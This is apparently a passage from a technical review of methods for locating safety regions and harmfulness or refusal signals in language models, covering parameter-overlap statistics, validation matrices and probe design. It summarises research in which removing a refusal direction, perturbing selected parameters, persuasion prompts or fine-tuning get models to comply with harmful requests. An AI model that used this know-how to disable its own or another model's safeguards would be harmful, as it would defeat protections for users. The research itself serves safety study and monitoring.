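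They then built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm. For SNIP and Wanda, they used five: cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence. Datasets that were closer in meaning had parameter sets that overlapped more, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda but only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron, which was tested on 12 categories. The SNIP and Wanda correlations are imprecise because five categories give only ten pairs, and those pairs aren't independent, since each category appears in four of them.

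Even if they are right, they don't necessarily count against the scores. A model might use partly different parameters to refuse requests about drugs and requests about hacking. In that case a good score should select different parameters for each, and it would be wrong to expect a single region for all harm.

### How much overlap to expect

Chance alone would produce almost no overlap. Two random sets that each contain 1 per cent of $N$ parameters share about $0.0001N$ and together cover $0.0199N$, so their expected overlap is about 0.005. For ten random sets it is

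$$\frac{0.01^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 10^{-19}$$

If SNIP's ten sets were chosen at random, a model with seven billion parameters would almost certainly not have any parameter in all ten, so SNIP's 0.29 is far above chance. NLSR's 0.01 is also far above chance, which is about one in ten million for ten sets that each contain 20 per cent of the parameters.

Studies of other properties have used the same kind of baseline. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compared the neurons that help detect text from different AI generators. The overlap between two generators' neurons averaged 0.073, which is low but about 24 times the 0.003 expected by chance.

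Chance is a low bar, though, because any two collections of English text will make a model use many of the same parameters. It is also useful to ask how much overlap a good method would produce. Suppose a model really has a core of safety parameters, and each run finds a share $r$ of the core and selects nothing else. If the runs miss parameters independently, the expected overlap of $n$ runs is approximately

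$$\text{IoU}_n = \frac{r^n}{1-(1-r)^n}$$

| Share of the core found in each run | Overlap of two runs | Overlap of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.90 |

If ten runs each find 90 per cent of a true core, with independent misses and no false inclusions, their overlap is only about 0.35, although any two of them overlap by 0.82. This is because a single miss removes a parameter from the intersection. Adding datasets cannot raise the overlap, and with independent misses it eventually approaches zero. Under these assumptions, SNIP's overlaps correspond to finding 88 to 93 per cent of a core each time, and Wanda's to 94 to 97 per cent.

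This calculation doesn't show that a core exists. SNIP's result would be much the same if 80 per cent of each set were common to all ten datasets and the other 20 per cent were unique to that set, because the ten-way overlap would be 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or 0.29. Measuring the overlap between two runs would help distinguish these cases, since it would be 0.67 with this 80/20 split and 0.79 if the runs were missing parts of a core at random.

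Counting how often each parameter is selected across runs would also help. In the 90 per cent example, keeping every parameter selected in at least five of the ten runs would recover more than 99.9 per cent of the core. If the ten sets were random, the same rule would keep fewer than 200 of seven billion parameters.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a related rule to find the parts of image models that recognise an object. The rule keeps a part only if its estimated probability of selection passes a threshold, whereas a fixed top-$K$ rule can include or exclude borderline parts by chance. Across 40 runs for each of 100 kinds of image, the average overlap between two runs was 0.973. This test was easier than the one for safety regions because only the random seed changed between runs.

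Small samples may explain part of the disagreement. *RACE* (2026) ranked neurons by their role in a programming task and compared the top 1 per cent found using smaller samples with the set found using all 378 examples. In the MLP layers, the overlap was 0.58 with 10 examples, 0.71 with 50 and 0.82 with 100. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 378 examples, so separate samples would probably agree less. Li and colleagues used 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, which may have been too few to determine the sets precisely.

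The overlap also depends on where the requests come from. Nine of the ten datasets were samples from the PKU collection, and the other was the original study's dataset. In Llama-3-8B, SafeNeuron's overlap without task-related neurons fell by 3.3 per cent when a PKU sample was added last, and by 23.7 per cent when the original study's dataset was added last. The final overlap was 0.19 in either order, so the nine PKU samples alone must have had an overlap of about 0.25. The overlap might be even lower across ten unrelated sources.

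Different parameter sets can also do nearly the same thing. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selected connections between features in Gemma-2-2B and used them to build vectors for reducing toxicity and sycophancy. When the examples were resampled, the selected connections overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Li and colleagues acknowledge that set overlap is a narrow measure and that a safety region might have a blurred boundary. They add that their results concern consistency and don't refute the methods' demonstrated effects in particular settings. That seems a better summary than their stronger claim that the methods appear to find dataset-specific patterns.

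### Why Wanda's sets overlap more

Wanda's overlap is much higher than SNIP's, but this may have little to do with safety. Wanda scores a weight by multiplying its size by the size of the input it receives. The weight is the same in every run, and as *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) explains, the texts affect the score only through the input. A very large weight can therefore rank near the top whether the texts are recipes or refusals. SNIP also uses the weight's size but multiplies it by a gradient, which can change much more from one dataset to another.

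This explanation is an inference from the formulas that Li and colleagues don't test, though some of their figures fit it. In Llama-2-7B, they took the top 1 per cent of parameters for safety and removed those that were also in the top 1 per cent for ordinary tasks. This cut Wanda's overlap from 0.57 to 0.31 and SNIP's from 0.29 to 0.20.

Those falls show how much of the common set isn't specific to safety. Let the union of the ten Wanda sets have size 1, so that the common set has size 0.57. Removing $a$ from the common set also removes at least $a$ from the union. The smallest $a$ that could reduce the overlap to 0.31 therefore satisfies

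$$\frac{0.57 - a}{1 - a} = 0.31$$

which gives $a \approx 0.38$. At least 66 per cent of the parameters that Wanda selects with all ten datasets must therefore also rank in the top 1 per cent for ordinary instructions. The same calculation for SNIP gives a minimum of 39 per cent.

Weight size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Wanda, removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B and measured perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better. Perplexity was 17.29 when the largest weights were kept and 7.25 when those with the highest Wanda scores were kept, so the inputs contribute a lot to the ranking. But perplexity hardly depended on which texts supplied the inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across five samples. Some inputs may be large for almost any text, which would also make Wanda's sets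 repeat, whether or not the weights in them are related to safety.

A direct test would compute Wanda scores from harmless text and measure how much of the "safety" set remained. Another would compare the set with random weights of similar magnitude. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used this kind of control in a pruning experiment, matching each targeted weight to a random one from the same matrix and the same tenth of the magnitude distribution. Sets as extreme as Wanda's top 1 per cent would probably need narrower magnitude groups.

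Wanda was more repeatable than SNIP but no better at finding parameters that affect safety. When Qi and colleagues added noise to 1 per cent of Llama3-8B's parameters, the model fully complied with 36.8 per cent of harmful requests if the parameters were chosen with Wanda, 37.6 per cent if they were chosen with SNIP, and 15.6 per cent if they were chosen at random.

### Neurons selected with a probe

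*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) reported much more stable sets of safety neurons. NeST is a method for making a model safer by retraining only those neurons. To find them, it takes each neuron's strongest activation in a prompt and trains a linear probe in each layer on these values to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It selects neurons whose probe weight is positive and, in the standard setting, more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.

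When Behrouzi and colleagues replaced one set of harmful prompts with another, the selected neurons overlapped by 0.90 on average across ten models (range 0.84 to 0.95). They conclude that the neurons respond to harmfulness in general and don't depend on a particular dataset.

The result from Behrouzi and colleagues is closer to the findings of Li and colleagues than it looks, because they compared only two datasets. Under the model of independent misses, an overlap of 0.90 between two datasets would fall to about 0.59 across ten, which is within the ranges for Wanda and SafeNeuron. Behrouzi and colleagues also used the same harmless prompts both times and did not first remove neurons important to ordinary tasks. The harmless prompts were reasoning questions, so a neuron that responds to how their style differs from that of the harmful prompts could appear in both sets.

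Changing only the random seed used to train the probe had a larger effect than changing the harmful dataset. The average overlap was 0.77 (0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B). Behrouzi and colleagues attribute this mainly to neurons near the cutoff and to redundant neurons. The dataset comparison kept the probe's settings fixed, so the overlap would probably be lower if both the dataset and the seed changed, as might happen when another team repeats the work.

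### Controlling false discoveries

In *Tripwire* (August 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues object to selecting neurons by their probe weights, because many different sets of weights can fit the same prompts equally well. This might help explain why the random seed matters so much in NeST. *Tripwire* instead scores each neuron separately, using 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 exam questions.

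The method keeps neurons that are more active on average for the harmful requests than for the ordinary instructions, and tests each difference for statistical significance. Testing a million neurons at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 50,000 false positives even if none of them responded to the difference. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure prevents this by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest $k$ for which

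$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The method accepts the first $k$ neurons, of which at most 5 per cent are expected to be false discoveries if its assumptions hold. It then excludes those whose activity on the exam questions is more than halfway from their ordinary level to their harmful level. Finally, it ranks the rest by AUROC and keeps a fixed number, such as 1,000 or 2,500.

A false discovery here means a neuron whose average activation is actually the same for both kinds of prompt. A neuron that responds to the topic or punctuation of the harmful requests counts as a true discovery. The procedure therefore protects against chance differences between prompts but not against measuring the wrong property.

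The significance test may not exclude many neurons, since Zhao and colleagues note that harmful and harmless prompts differ statistically on almost every neuron. With 200 prompts per group, a difference of half a standard deviation gives a $t$ statistic of 5, which is highly significant, but the neuron's AUROC would be only about 0.64 if its activations were normally distributed. In that case, the ranking and the fixed limit determine most of the selection. Scoring each neuron separately removes the dependence on a probe's random seed, but the main experiments test how well the method resists attacks and don't check whether new prompts would select the same neurons.

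### Why this is reliability

Convergent identifiability is a form of reliability, despite its name. Convergent evidence requires different methods, but Li and colleagues used the same method on different datasets. Any irrelevant bias in a method can reappear with every dataset.

SNIP, for example, can give a high score to a parameter that affects only the wording of a refusal. Li and colleagues describe the refusals in their datasets as largely uniform in meaning, so such a parameter could score high all ten times. If SNIP selected only such parameters, its ten sets could be identical and still leave out the parameters the model uses to recognise harm.

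Low reliability limits how much convergent evidence researchers can find. In classical test theory, the correlation between two scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, provided their errors are independent. If one score has a reliability of 0.5 and another 0.8, the highest possible correlation is 0.63, even if both measure exactly the same property. Two methods for finding safety parameters could therefore disagree partly because each finds somewhat different parameters when it is repeated.

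## Whether different methods of measurement agree

A score may be consistent across datasets because it makes the same mistake on each, so researchers also need to know whether a different method gives the same answer. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a scale that runs from reliability, which is agreement between measurements of a trait by methods as similar as possible, to validity, which is agreement between measurements by methods as different as possible. Agreement between two probes trained on different prompts is near the reliability end, while agreement between a probe and a panel of human raters is near the validity end.

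### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske regarded every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can make the scores vary. If a harmfulness probe and a refusal probe correlate at 0.7, harmfulness and refusal may be closely related. Or both probes may respond to something that affects any probe at that layer, such as the length of the prompt. To tell these apart, researchers need at least two traits and two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlation between every pair of trait-method combinations, and Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria for reading it:

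1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods researchers use.

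The first criterion concerns convergent evidence and the others discriminant evidence.

Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second criterion, though it may look easy to meet. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, but their ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of mental alertness that used other methods, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

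### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers measure three traits for each of 500 requests: the harmfulness of the request, how strongly the model refuses it, and the sensitivity of its topic. A history student's question about poison gas has a sensitive topic but is harmless. The researchers use three methods:

- **Probes** read each trait from the activation at the end of the request.
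- **People** rate the harmfulness and the topic, and read ten of the model's replies to judge how fully it refused.
- **The model** gives a number for each trait when the researchers ask it in a separate conversation.

All the correlations below are invented. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between different measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
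|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Probe: harmfulness | (0.80) | | | | | | | | |
| 2. Probe: refusal | 0.48 | (0.80) | | | | | | | |
| 3. Probe: topic | 0.42 | 0.35 | (0.80) | | | | | | |
| 4. People: harmfulness | **0.72** | 0.36 | 0.29 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| 5. People: refusal | 0.36 | **0.72** | 0.22 | 0.50 | (0.90) | | | | |
| 6. People: topic | 0.29 | 0.22 | **0.72** | 0.41 | 0.33 | (0.90) | | | |
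| 7. Model: harmfulness | **0.56** | 0.28 | 0.22 | **0.63** | 0.32 | 0.25 | (0.74) | | |
| 8. Model: refusal | 0.28 | **0.56** | 0.17 | 0.32 | **0.63** | 0.19 | 0.50 | (0.74) | |
| 9. Model: topic | 0.22 | 0.17 | **0.56** | 0.25 | 0.19 | **0.63** | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.74) |

This matrix supports the harmfulness probe. The lowest bold value is 0.56, while no correlation between different traits is above 0.50, even when the method is the same. In every block, harmfulness correlates most strongly with refusal, and refusal correlates least strongly with topic.

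The numbers come from a simple model in which each standardised score is

$$x = a\,T + b\,M + e$$

where $T$ is the trait, $M$ is a bias common to all scores from one method, and $e$ is random error. If $\rho$ is the true correlation between two traits and the methods' biases are independent, the expected correlations are:

| Pair of measures | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | $a_1 a_2$ |
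| Different traits, same method | $a^2\rho + b^2$ |
| Different traits, different methods | $a_1 a_2\,\rho$ |

The example sets $\rho$ at 0.5 for harmfulness and refusal, 0.4 for harmfulness and topic, and 0.3 for refusal and topic. The probes have $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, so 64 per cent of the variance in their scores comes from the trait and 16 per cent from the method. (For people, $a$ and $b$ are 0.9 and 0.3, and for the model's answers 0.7 and 0.5.) Now suppose the probes have the opposite balance, with 16 per cent from the trait and 64 per cent from the method. Their reliability is still 0.80, but the harmfulness probe's correlations change:

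| Harmfulness probe compared with | Supportive pattern | Method variance |
|---|---|---|
| People's harmfulness ratings | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| The model's harmfulness ratings | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| The refusal probe | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| The topic probe | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| People's refusal ratings | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| People's topic ratings | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| The model's refusal ratings | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| The model's topic ratings | 0.22 | 0.11 |

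In the second pattern, the harmfulness probe correlates twice as strongly with the refusal probe (0.72) as with people's harmfulness ratings (0.36). It still passes the first two criteria, since 0.36 is well above zero for 500 requests and higher than 0.18. Researchers who reported only the 0.36 might call it moderate support for the probe. With only the probes, they might conclude from the 0.72 that the model hardly distinguishes harmfulness from refusal, although the true correlation between the two is 0.5.

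A low correlation with people's ratings isn't necessarily a failure if the score is supposed to capture the model's own judgment.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes using the matrix to evaluate language models, with direct, reworded and translated prompts as the methods. These methods are quite similar because they all rely on the model's replies, so agreement between them would be closer to reliability than to validity.

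### The 2026 revision

Campbell and Fiske's original matrix uses raw correlations, which random error pulls towards zero. In the invented example, the probe and the model's answers correlate at 0.56 for harmfulness, but their reliabilities are only 0.80 and 0.74. The standard correction for this gives $0.56/\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.74}$, or 0.73. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep Campbell and Fiske's logic but replace the raw correlations. They measure each trait with several questions and estimate the correlations between the underlying traits in one statistical model. For a probe, the equivalent of several questions might be several probes trained on separate sets of prompts.

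They also test each criterion formally instead of judging the matrix by eye, and add a fifth criterion, that the average correlation between traits should be similar for every method. In their example, 18,047 school students answered questions about their motivation in five subjects. The same trait in two subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject.

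The example uses school subjects where the original matrix has methods, but enjoying physics is not another way of measuring whether someone enjoys maths. Marsh and colleagues made this substitution deliberately, because they treat the two sides of the matrix as equally meaningful. For internal scores, the system prompt could be treated either as a method or, like the school subjects, as part of what is being measured, depending on what the score is supposed to measure.

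Agreement also depends on which values researchers correlate. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used two text-analysis tools to score online posts for psychological traits. Within a single post, the two tools' scores across the traits correlated at 0.71 on average, but for a single trait across posts, the average correlation was only 0.06. This can happen if both tools give the same traits higher scores in almost every post. The paper attributes the low figure to differences in calibration, but shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation. A harmfulness score has to rank requests, so the correlation across requests is the relevant one.

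### Probes and the model's own ratings

An obvious way to check whether a probe measures a model's judgment is to ask the model for that judgment. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, did this for four emotional or motivational states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, then removed the question before continuing. They compared the rating with the probe's score for the same state, measured both before and after the question.

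The rating was only weakly related to the state before the question. A probe score one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. For probe scores taken after the question, the range was 0.09 to 0.33. Asking the question also moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as much.

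This is in effect a multitrait-multimethod design with four traits and two methods, and the ratings mostly fail the second criterion. Even after the question, a rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, when about eight would be expected if the four probes were interchangeable. The match wasn't entirely random, because the ratings were more specifically related to their own probes than they were when the researchers shuffled the probes' labels. The ratings of different states also correlated with one another at 0.23, while the probe scores before the question correlated slightly negatively, which looks like method variance in the ratings.

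The disagreement doesn't seem to come from bad probes. When the researchers steered activations along a probe's direction, another model could usually identify from the replies which way they had steered. Steering also changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the models do use these directions when they answer. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe applied after the question may partly read the rating the model is about to give.

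A model's ratings of harmfulness may work better, since the question is about a text the model is given rather than the model's own state. But a study that compares these ratings with a probe should take the probe's score in a run without the rating question, because the question could change that score.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes and sparse autoencoders are both trained on activations, but only probes use labels. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether each could recover concepts whose true values were known. They generated sentences from a grammar that fixed each one's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then ran them through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For every concept, they found the autoencoder feature that correlated best with the true label and compared it with a probe's output.

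Probes did substantially better than the autoencoders, except when two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. The autoencoders spread the information across several features, and it generally took about ten to match the accuracy of using all of them. A single autoencoder feature may therefore disagree with a probe because it captures only part of the concept.

Mueller and colleagues compared each method with the labels and did not compare the methods with each other. Agreement with the truth puts only loose limits on agreement between methods. If two scores correlate with the true label at $r_1$ and $r_2$, the correlation between them lies in the range

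$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With correlations of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the two scores could correlate with each other at anything from 0.19 to 0.89.

Supervised methods can also locate the same concept in different places. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared logistic regression with LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept from activations. The concepts were gender and profession, in BERT's activations for short biographies. For each concept, each method found a subspace (a small set of directions) from which a classifier could read the concept as accurately as from the full activation.

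But the subspaces were different. A classifier could still read much of the information after Naowarat and colleagues removed the subspace that logistic regression had found, whereas it could read almost none after they removed the one that LEACE had found. They conclude that a model may store the same information redundantly, and that results based on one method's subspace may not hold for another's. This fits Llorente-Saguer's finding that two accurate harmfulness directions can be 73 degrees apart.

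Unlike those two studies, the Google DeepMind team's comparison in Gemma 2 9B measured harmfulness, and linear probes were again more accurate than autoencoder features. To judge whether the two methods agree, it would help to know how strongly their scores correlate across the same requests, especially among requests that people label alike. If the scores correlate only because both separate harmful requests from harmless ones, they may depend on different cues.

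### Agreement that comes from a shared judge

Two methods can also agree because they share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a possible case. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave them to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five reliable scales. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three judge models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

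On the responsiveness scale (roughly, how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request), the models' descriptions of themselves correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Someone who used only the judges would have thought the questionnaire worked fairly well. The judges' ratings correlated 0.59 with people's, so the judges were not simply bad at the task. No judge rated models from its own developer, and the result held when Contreras controlled for the length and formatting of the replies.

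The evidence is suggestive at best. Averaged over the five scales, self-reports correlated only weakly with judges' scores (0.13) and people's scores (0.09). The difference for responsiveness had a p-value of 0.042, uncorrected for testing several scales. If a single trait explained all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-reports and people's scores should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation was lower, at 0.18, but with only 25 models this could be due to chance.

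For probes the danger is more direct, because researchers often use a judge model to label the training data. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 test requests and makes 100 mistakes, all of them harmless questions about weapons that it calls harmful. One probe has learned to copy the judge exactly, and another has learned to recognise harm correctly:

| | Accuracy by the judge's labels | Accuracy by correct labels |
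|---|---|---|
| Probe that copies the judge | 100% | 90% |
| Probe that recognises harm | 90% | 100% |

Researchers who use the judge's labels to choose between these probes will pick the worse one. Holding out part of the data doesn't help if the same judge labelled it. A probe can learn the judge's mistakes if they follow a pattern that the activations also contain, perhaps one related to topic or wording. It couldn't learn random mistakes, which would lower the measured accuracy of both probes about equally.

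Campbell and Fiske wrote that when two methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise, including those for the same trait. Researchers should then look at how far the same-trait correlations exceed the neighbouring correlations between different traits, and put less weight on their absolute size. A probe trained on a judge's labels overlaps heavily with that judge's later ratings, so the two hardly count as separate methods.

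Adding more judges reduces only the errors that the judges don't share. People need to label at least part of the test set. That part should include requests on which the probe and the judge agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss every mistake they both make.

### Scores with different units

Researchers can't add a parameter score directly to a correlation matrix computed across requests, because a correlation needs both scores for each item. An activation score belongs to a request, while a SNIP score belongs to a parameter. *GradShield* (2026) adds another unit by scoring each fine-tuning example according to how much safer the model would be, on average, if training had left that example out.

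One way to compare activation-based and parameter-based scores is to reduce each to a single value per fine-tuned model. On the activation side, *DataShield* (2026) ran a fixed set of harmful prompts through Llama3-8B before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Projections onto a harmfulness direction barely changed, while projections onto a compliance direction rose considerably more. On the parameter side, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned selected parameters before fine-tuning on ordinary data. Pruning lowered the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's replies from 0.300 to 0.036 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.224 to 0.153 in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

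A study of agreement would need both kinds of value for many fine-tuned versions of the same model. It could start with 60 LoRA adapters, trained on harmless, mildly harmful and very harmful data, and vary the training method separately from the data. A second trait, loss of general ability, would make it a multitrait-multimethod study:

| Method | Loss of safety | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|
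| Activations | Average change in harmfulness score on 200 fixed harmful requests | Average change in a correctness probe's score on 200 fixed exam answers |
| Parameters | Overlap Score calculated from safe replies | Overlap Score calculated from ordinary replies |
| Behaviour | Change in the share of harmful requests the model complies with | Change in exam accuracy |

The two internal measures of lost safety should correlate more strongly with each other and with harmful behaviour than either does with lost ability. Longer training could raise all six values, so the researchers would need to compare adapters with updates of similar size. The Overlap Score has no sign, while the activation measure can move in either direction, so they would also need to account for that difference.

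Agreement between methods also depends on which parameters are measured. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports activations and weight changes for fine-tuned reward models. The vector that turns the last activation into a reward hardly changed during fine-tuning, although the activations' alignment with it did. A parameter score based on that vector alone would therefore have had almost no change to compare with the change in activations.

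Sixty adapters is a lot to train, but a smaller study would estimate the correlation imprecisely. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. With 60, the interval runs from 0.28 to 0.67, provided the adapters are independent. Even a high correlation would support using the scores only to compare models, not requests. To check agreement across requests, researchers could remove the safety region, measure how much the model's refusal rate falls for each request, and correlate those changes with the probe's scores.

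## Telling harmfulness apart from refusal

Models with safety training refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests may therefore learn to detect that the model is about to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 490 of 500 harmful requests and 10 of 500 harmless ones. A score that was 1 before every refusal and 0 otherwise would have an AUROC of 0.98 for harmfulness. Only the 20 requests that the model handles wrongly can distinguish this score from a real measure of harmfulness.

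| Request | Score if the probe reads harmfulness | Score if the probe reads refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | High | High |
| Harmless, accepted | Low | Low |
| Harmful, accepted | High | Low |
| Harmless, refused | Low | High |

The third row matters most in practice. A refusal score would miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, and those are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

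### The refusal direction

The best-known refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed it by applying difference-in-means to activations from harmful and harmless instructions, read after the chat markers that follow each instruction. Removing this direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether replies were harmful.

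Llorente-Saguer notes that difference-in-means directions for harmfulness and refusal differ only in where researchers read the activations and how they check the result. Researchers check a harmfulness direction by how well it separates harmful from harmless requests, and a refusal direction by whether it changes refusals, so a vector that passes both checks could be given either label.

### Two token positions

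Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a place in the prompt where a model's activations distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They had noticed that a model may stop refusing a request if they remove the chat markers after it, which suggested that the refusal forms at the markers. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the entire prompt, in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

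At each position, they took two clusters, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted, and checked which one the other requests were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the prompt, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse them.

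Models that refuse harmless requests often do so because the requests sound dangerous. A score that responded only to alarming words should therefore have put the refused harmless requests with the harmful ones, but at the last instruction token they were on the harmless side.

This result raises doubts about the many harmfulness probes that read the last chat marker, because activations there seem to reflect refusal. Llorente-Saguer's probes caught more harmful requests when the prompts had chat markers, but part of that gain may have come from detecting that the model was about to refuse.

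Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, from the clusters at the instruction token. It was 75 per cent accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the internal harmfulness signal. A score that only tracked refusal should have failed in both cases.

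### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues defined their harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the instruction token. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request's activations makes the models refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the directions differ. The reply inversion task avoids this problem by having the model judge whether a request could cause harm instead of carrying it out. The model is instructed to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a model that recognises harm should give the answer that sounds like agreement rather than refusal.

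Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | Normal answer | Change to the activations | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

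The second row is weak evidence, because the answer would also stay "No" if the refusal direction had no effect. The last row is more useful, because the answer about the bomb changes from "Certainly" to "No". It would have stayed "Certainly" if the refusal direction made the model represent the request as more harmful.

One reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", that would undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. They thought the direction elicits words with a refusing sense, and that whether the result is a true refusal depends on the context. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like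 "No".

The reply suggests that the refusal direction may represent a tendency to start with certain words, and that a probe based on it may measure only that tendency. The objection is weaker against the harmfulness direction. When researchers add this direction to an ordinary request, such as how to make a cake, the models start refusing. Merely making a model more agreeable would not cause these refusals, although it would explain the change from "No" to "Certainly". Researchers could also test this explanation by swapping the two answer words, because the harmfulness direction should then push the answer about the cake towards "No".

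Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added a harmfulness direction to two other models and reversed 33 per cent of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which compared the harmfulness direction with random ones of the same size, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen result alone.

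### Harmfulness without safety training

Base models offer another way to separate harmfulness from refusal, because they have had no safety training and have little refusal for a probe to detect. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their chat versions. They trained probes on what each layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream, and separately measured how much each addition moves the model towards refusing.

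For the second measurement, they converted an activation $h$ into a score $z$ for each possible next token, as if the model had stopped computing at that point. They then compared a set of refusing words, $\mathcal{R}$, with a set of complying words, $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Suppose each set contains one word. Before an MLP acts on a harmful request, "Sorry" scores 2 and "Sure" scores 5, so the RES is −3. Afterwards, "Sorry" scores 6 and "Sure" scores 4, so the RES is 2. The MLP has raised the RES by 5. If it raises the RES by 1 for harmless requests, the harm-selective part is 4.

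Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training, including safety training, did not systematically improve the probes' AUROC. But the harm-selective refusal signal written by the MLPs increased in all 18 pairs, and the median share written in the last quarter of the network rose from 23 to 64 per cent. In six models that reason before they answer, harmfulness was readable throughout the reasoning, but a strong refusal signal was written only where the answer began.

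This agrees with Llorente-Saguer's results for smaller base models. It doesn't show that a particular probe in a chat model ignores refusal, because a probe trained on the chat model's activations can use any signals in them, including any related to refusal. A safer method is to fit the direction in the base model and apply it to the chat model. When Llorente-Saguer did this, AUROC fell by no more than 0.010 in three of the four model families. The exception was Gemma-3.

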